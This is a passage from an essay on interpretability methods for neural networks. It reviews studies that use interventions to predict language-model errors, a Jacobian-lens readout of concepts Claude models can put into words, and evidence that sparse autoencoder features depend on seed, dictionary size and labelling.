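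Wu and his co-authors are right that a state is not suspicious just because it contains a component that has no effect on the next layer. Unit h₃ of the equality network is half of h₃ + h₄, which the next layer uses, plus half of h₃ − h₄, which has no effect on it. This doesn't rule out h₃ taking part in the computation. But h₃ + h₄ varies between inputs in normal runs, while u₂ does not. Interventions are therefore still useful, but a successful patch needs a further check of whether the pathway is active without intervention.

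This matters for Harding's test of use because the combination of u₁ and u₂ carries information about x, and changing it changes the answer in the expected way, yet the network does not use that combination to reach its answer. A claim of use that rests only on a successful patch may therefore describe something the network could do but does not.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

One way to test whether a network uses something researchers have located in it is to see what else they can predict with it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used located variables to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they altered a task.

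In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. One algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers located variables for these checks with distributed alignment search, the method from the rotation experiment. When they then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

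Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the located state from a new question and puts it into questions of the familiar kind that the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts, the new question has probably produced the variable in a usable form, and the model's answer to it is likely to be correct. If the transplanted state often fails to produce the predicted answer, an error is more likely.

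They compared this with two approaches that don't need to know how the model solves the task. One relies on the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to its own words. The other is a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last word or symbol of the question. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the results for altered tasks were:

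| Task and alteration | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the question | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| choosing between two names, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter instruction task, rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

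Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten altered tasks, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The contrast with the probe was most striking for prices. The probe scored 0.955 before the change of currency, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but dropped to 0.63 afterwards. Many states are related to correctness on familiar questions, but only some remain so when the questions change, and these were mostly the ones that affected the answer.

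The advantage depends on how much researchers already know. For prices in a new currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 only when the researchers told it how to recognise the answer in the model's output. A simpler version that looked at the first few words scored 0.62, no better than the alternatives. On the unaltered multiple-choice exam, confidence did slightly better (0.81 against 0.785). The exam's questions range from law to algebra, and the researchers knew only how the model chooses among lettered options. Some states in early layers had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

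Geiger and colleagues cite the study as support for their view that a good account of a network's algorithm should help predict behaviour on new inputs. The study does support that view, but it does not show that a representational claim predicts more than a description of the network's operations. Counterfactual simulation relies entirely on such a description, whereas confidence and probes are not descriptions of operations. In counterfactual simulation, researchers transplant a state and observe the result, and the procedure would be the same if they called the state a causal mediator. A complete list of operations would also predict every answer, since carrying it out is the same as running the model.

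The researchers also relied on content in two other ways. They found the variables because they were looking for something that tracks whether a price is above a bound, and they wanted to predict whether the model's answers were correct about prices. Someone with only the list of operations could work out that the model answers "yes" but would need to know what the question was about to tell whether that answer is a mistake.

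### States that a model can put into words

The experiments so far looked for one chosen property at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead searches for states by what they dispose a model to say. It studies Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change to an activation raises or lowers the score of each word or part of a word the model might produce, now or later in the text. This effect depends on the context. In the equality network, raising h₃ slightly from 0 lowers the output when the shapes differ but raises it when they match. Gurnee and colleagues average the effects over positions in a thousand texts, so each layer has one direction per word. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely, on average,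 to produce "spider". To read an activation, they rank the words by how strongly the activation points along each word's direction.

Unlike training a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to supply labels such as "this text is about spiders". The word attached to a direction comes from the direction's average effect on the model's output. That effect alone makes the state look more like a command to output "spider" than a record of a spider, so it matters what else the state does.

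When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

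The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than other states carrying the same information. For each of ninety questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept by averaging activations over texts that imply it, without using the lens. They then split the probe into a combination of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The combination typically made up 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the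 time, and 6% when the researchers held the word directions at their original values. The remainder therefore had little effect on the answer except through the word directions.

Another experiment comes closer to meeting Krakauer and Ramsey's standard, that higher-level operations can use a state in different ways. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, and the same swap made it give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A state that stands for the country would explain these answers, but one that only prompted the model to say "China" would not. However, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength.

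The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present, and results were worst for numbers. This could mean that the model handles such concepts through other states. But the method exchanges the values it finds, so a weakly present concept also produces a smaller swap, and the pattern is partly a result of how the intervention works.

The clearest separation of information present from information used comes from texts in different languages. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

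| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| say whether the passage switches language partway | yes | yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. Over eight passages, swapping it almost always changed the answer in the first two tasks but had little effect in the other two. The model evidently has the information when it continues the text in Spanish, but it must get it from somewhere other than this state. A researcher who looked only at the readout would have concluded that the model uses this state to do so.

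In a related test, the model had to continue a text while keeping its lines about the same length. Numbers hardly ever appeared in the readout, and swapping them did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and one swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems able to move a count into a form it can report when a task requires it.

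Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that do not depend on the word directions "automatic", and compare the states that do support report and reasoning to the consciously accessible part of human thought. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. They suggest that independence from these directions could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, automatic tasks proceed without the directions by definition, so the discovery is which tasks are automatic and which are not. Gurnee and colleagues say that this division doesn't always match what we would expect from people. They also describe the lens as incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single item.

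The results complicate the claim that a model "represents the passage as Spanish." At least two internal states seem to carry the information, one that the model uses to name the language or an author, and another that it uses to keep writing. They could have the same content and still be different vehicles with different effects. To predict what the model will do when one of them changes, we have to specify which state we mean and which task it serves.

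## Dictionary learning: whether the features found belong to the network

The Jacobian lens is limited to a model's vocabulary. Researchers who want to find a model's features without choosing them in advance usually train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The autoencoder learns its own list of directions, and people or language models then label them. Two autoencoders can learn different lists from the same model, so it is unclear whether either list describes the model.

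### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. Its main motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more features than an activation has values. It can do so by giving the features overlapping directions and having only a few present at once. An activation x is then a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a number for how strongly its feature is present. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. The standard version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, has two steps:

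- Encoder: z = f(W x + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The encoder turns the activation into m numbers, z₁ to zₘ. W and b are learned weights and constants, and f is a function, such as ReLU, that makes most of the numbers zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each d is a learned direction, called a dictionary entry, and the matching z is the amount of it to add. The term c is another list of learned constants. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries, 32 for every value in the activation.

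Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the entries' values, so a larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. Some versions limit the number of active entries directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

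The loss does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards. Researchers hope the directions that rebuild activations accurately and sparsely are also the ones the network uses.

### Six entries or nine

This hope can fail, for example, in a network that recognises coloured shapes. Suppose each input is a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue, and the network has one direction for each colour and one for each shape. The six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The activation for a red circle is the "red" direction plus the "circle" direction.

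A dictionary of these six directions rebuilds every activation perfectly, using two entries with a value of 1 each. A dictionary of nine entries, one for each combination, also does this perfectly, using only one entry for each activation. If that entry also has length 1, its value is √2, the length of the activation.

| Dictionary | Active entries per picture | Sum of their values | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
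|---|---|---|---|
| three colours and three shapes | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| nine combinations | 1 | 1.41 | 0.141 |

The loss is lower for the nine combinations, even though we assumed the network has separate directions for colour and shape. An autoencoder with room for only six entries could not learn all nine, so the result depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose. The nine entries can also generalise worse. If the training pictures included no blue triangles, the larger dictionary would have no entry for one, while the smaller dictionary could still combine "blue" and "triangle".

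Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a related problem called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both are active on "Lily", which adds to the penalty. Training can reduce it by narrowing the general entry to women's names other than "Lily". Few people would think of that category, and the loss gives no reason to think the network uses it.

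Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to counteract both problems by requiring small groups of entries to rebuild the activations on their own, which favours general entries. Grindrod notes that they have reduced both problems, but he doubts that they find basic units of meaning.

### Larger dictionaries and different starting points

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. A single entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two entries in the next and eleven in the largest. The example of the coloured shapes shows that a larger dictionary's finer entries are not necessarily closer to the network's own variables.

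Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries split old entries or add new ones. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others resembled existing entries and could only replace them. Larger dictionaries therefore add new entries and also split old ones. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the entries themselves, which broke an entry for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". On this evidence, small dictionaries are incomplete and the entries of large ones can be divided further.

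The features found also depend on the seed, the random numbers with which training begins. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries recurred across seeds.

Work by Korznikov and colleagues may help explain this. They noticed that an autoencoder's loss stops falling early in training, when the decoder's directions are still close to their random starting values. If small adjustments are enough for a good reconstruction, different starting values will often lead to different dictionaries.

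### A test with known features

Nobody can check a real model's dictionary against the correct list of features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the right number of entries and of active entries.

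When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none; BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet their reconstructions had about 67% less squared error than always guessing the average activation, which the researchers say people would normally consider reasonably strong.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect recovery in an easier setting, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and a well-chosen penalty.

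These experiments assume the superposition hypothesis, so they are not evidence that real activations have this structure. But they show that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the features that produced them.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect tests, such as how well people or language models can describe its entries. To find out what these tests measure, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders while restricting one part to random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random. In another, they could move but had to stay near their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs would activate each entry. The results were close to those of ordinary autoencoders:

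| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| rebuilding the activation | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| describing when entries are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| finding entries that match a given concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The control is less severe than it may sound, because each version still learns something. If the decoder is fixed, for example, the encoder can still learn to activate an entry on texts about coffee. The description test depends only on when an entry is active, so the entry can score well even though its direction is random.

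The version with restricted movement also has more freedom than "near" suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction at this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that was originally at a right angle to it. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

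The results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues interpret them the same way. A good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's features, because an autoencoder with random parts can score almost as well.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues kept the autoencoders normal and randomised the network instead, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some copies they randomised all the weights, while in others they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first encodes each word or part of a word. They also used models saved before any training. As a control, they gave a trained model new random numbers every time a word occurred, so that it received no consistent information about any word.

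They then tested 100 entries from each autoencoder. For each entry, a language model wrote a description based on texts on which the entry was active. A language model then had to use this description to distinguish texts with the activating words marked from texts with the wrong words marked.

Trained and random networks often had similar scores, especially among the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks did worse than the trained ones. The results for reconstructing activations followed a similar pattern.

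A random network can yield such entries because it preserves structure from its input. If an activation is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the directions of two words, multiplying it by a table of weights W gives a₁Wf₁ + a₂Wf₂. The directions change, but the amounts a₁ and a₂ stay the same. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that much of this structure can also survive functions such as ReLU.

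Entries from random and trained networks differ in a way that the average scores don't reflect. In one random network, an entry was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority. An entry in an untrained model responded to "trainers", meaning either shoes or people. In the trained models, entries in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words. Only trained models had entries that were active on many different words and still easy to describe.

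Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also mention earlier work in which dictionaries for a trained chess network captured meaningful structure much better than those for a random one. Chess and language may differ partly because words are already rare and meaningful before a language model processes them, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not present in the input in this way.

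The entry for "Stark" describes a real pattern in the random network's activations. But no training has given that pattern a function, so on Shea's account it has no content. Someone who saw only the entry and its score might still conclude that the network had learned to represent authority.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised a more general objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. An autoencoder trained only on activations may find features of the activations but miss features of the model.

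In the equality network, for example, if all sixteen inputs are equally common, the four units h₁ to h₄ make a perfect dictionary for the first hidden layer, and their active values sum to 1 on average. A dictionary with eight entries, one for each direction in which a non-zero activation can point, is also perfect, but its average sum is about 0.85. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower penalty, even though it includes an entry for "square, then diamond, and smiling, then frowning". The rest of the network doesn't use this combination as such, because every later unit depends only on whether each pair matches. This can't be determined from the first hidden layer's activations, because it follows from the weights of the next layer.

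An alternative is to decompose the weights, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes one way to do this. The method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on in fixed proportions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should matter for any one input. For each input, a small extra network estimates how much each piece matters. The method shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

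The first layer of the equality network divides into two such pieces. One compares the shapes by computing x₁ − x₂, which it adds to h₁ and subtracts from h₂. The other compares the faces in the same way, using x₃ − x₄, h₃ and h₄. When the faces match, x₃ − x₄ is 0, so we can remove the second piece without changing anything. There is no piece for a particular combination of shapes and faces.

But the data can affect this method too. Suppose x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄ were always equal in the inputs we used. We could then replace the two pieces with one that computes x₁ − x₂ and passes it to all four units, and another that computes (x₃ − x₄) − (x₁ − x₂). The second piece would always give 0, so only the first would matter. This decomposition is sparser, but it no longer separates the two comparisons.

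Bushnaq and his co-authors showed that their method recovers known mechanisms in toy networks. Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model and found pieces of GPT-2's weights connected with golf and basketball. GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and most other models studied with sparse autoencoders, so these results don't yet show that the method works as well on models that large.

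### Coffee and coffins

Researchers often test an entry by steering, which means raising or lowering its value while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and public dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers.

One dictionary entry, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on English, German and Japanese texts about coffee, and more active the more relevant the text was. Raising its value made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Another entry, for regret and sadness, made the model continue cheerful openings with sad stories.

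In layer 29, however, an entry labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers lowered the entry's value and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". An entry for Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and an entry for exposure to hazards was also active on exposure in photography.

In the coffin case, the entry's activity and its effect on the output both fit the letters "coff", so the entry may well correspond to something the network uses. The label is wrong, apparently because the language model that wrote it was given mostly examples about coffee. This kind of mistake doesn't show that the network lacks the corresponding state, but a person who relied on the label would be wrong about what the state does.

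Other results are harder to fix by relabelling the entry. Slightly raising an entry for tennis changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when the researchers doubled the strength. An entry for coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5, produced tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. An entry for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird. An entry supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all words and word parts.

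Layer 18 alone had five entries for coffee. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. Only the entry for café culture responded most strongly to its own terms, so the labels did little to distinguish the five. Across all the layers, three entries had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently when the model read text and when the researchers steered it.

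Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such failures are. They argue that a method for safety-critical uses should not fail in ways that are so easy to find. They also cite Anthropic's own study, in which an entry's level of activity predicted its effect on the output much less well than an estimate that accounted for the entry's influence on the output. They recommend that researchers focus on what an entry changes and how reliably.

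Successful steering shows that adding a direction has an effect, but not that the dictionary found the network's own variables. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with random parts made targeted changes as well as fully trained ones did. Steering can also set a feature to a higher strength than it ever reaches in normal use, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Whether features must be countable

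Grindrod asks what learned dictionaries imply about the meanings of words. He has argued that language models treat meaning holistically, so that a word's meaning depends on how close it is to other words in the model's activation space. Learned dictionaries suggest a rival view, that the meaning of "king" consists of features such as royal, masculine and leader.

Someone might defend this view by saying that if several entries add up to an activation, they must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns will be identical, so you can rebuild some words from the columns of others. The columns are parts of the printed words but not of their meanings, and a different font would produce different columns.

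This is a good reply to an argument from reconstruction alone. Grindrod acknowledges that dictionary entries have an advantage over the columns because people can often interpret them, so he also examines the entries themselves. For "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, an early dictionary had four notably active entries: forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that make "me" or "myself" likely to follow, and verbs about the body. All four are informative about the word's role in the sentence, but the first already covers most of the word's meaning. He also notes that a dictionary with tens of millions of entries has more entries than the model has words, which we would not expect of basic building blocks.

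Grindrod prefers to treat features as further items alongside words in a network of similarities. This raises the problem of whether features are countable, because between any two directions there is a third. The activation space therefore has infinitely many candidates, and it is hard to see how they could all be separate points in the network. He answers that most of them probably mean nothing, since we do not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall.

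The features in his network have to be separate, which is a stronger condition than being countable. Fractions, for example, are countable in the mathematical sense, but there is always another fraction between any two. His answer also relies on intuitions about meaning, which may reflect the labels people would accept more than the directions a model distinguishes.

The weights can give a better reason to ignore most of the candidates. In the equality network, h₃ and h₄ allow infinitely many directions, but the next layer uses only h₃ + h₄. A network can therefore use a few separate directions in a continuous space. It can also use something other than single directions, as the modular-addition network does when it combines cosines and sines in pairs.

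### From a different dictionary to an unreal feature

The features in a dictionary can be real even though the dictionary depends on its size, its seed and the type of autoencoder. This dependence would show that they are not real only if every good method would find the same real features. In the test with artificial activations, all 3,200 features were real in the relevant sense, because the researchers had used them to produce the activations. TopK found nearly all of them and BatchTopK found three, so the methods disagreed because BatchTopK had failed.

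Two methods can also give different results when both succeed, just as a map of a country's administrative districts and a map of its river basins can both be accurate. In the coloured-shapes example, the activation for a red circle can be described correctly as the sum of the "red" and "circle" directions or as pointing exactly in the "red circle" direction. Wu and colleagues similarly showed that two teams had given different but correct descriptions of the same units in networks that combine rearrangements.

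One proposal would handle this variety by placing features on a scale. At one end, every input has its own entry, as if the dictionary had memorised the data. In the middle, entries divide the inputs into cases, such as the nine combinations of colour and shape. The other end has the variables the network computes with. A dictionary of cases can be useful even if it doesn't contain those variables. Software testers often divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and test a few from each. If researchers can confirm that a network treats all pictures of the same colour and shape alike, they can check nine cases instead of every picture. If a model has memorised many celebrities' birthdays, an entry for each one may be close to how the model works.

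The dependence on method counts against some stronger claims. When a layer is said to have 73,728 features, researchers chose that number. The strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a large enough dictionary would completely describe a model, is harder to defend if larger dictionaries keep dividing old entries. And if an entry appears with only one seed, while dictionaries without it reconstruct the activations equally well, reconstruction accuracy gives us no reason to think that the network relies on that entry. Evidence that it does has to come from the weights or from interventions.

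Appearing in every dictionary also doesn't show that an entry belongs to the network. An entry for the word "Stark" would probably appear in any dictionary of the random network, because the word is in the data and the network preserves it. Agreement between methods can show that a pattern in the activations is robust, but not that a trained network uses it.

In the coloured-shapes example, the next layer determines which dictionary contains the network's variables. If that layer has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, the six entries match what it takes as input. If it has one unit for each combination, the nine entries are at least as good a candidate for the network's variables. The activations are the same in both cases, so an autoencoder given only those activations cannot distinguish the two networks.
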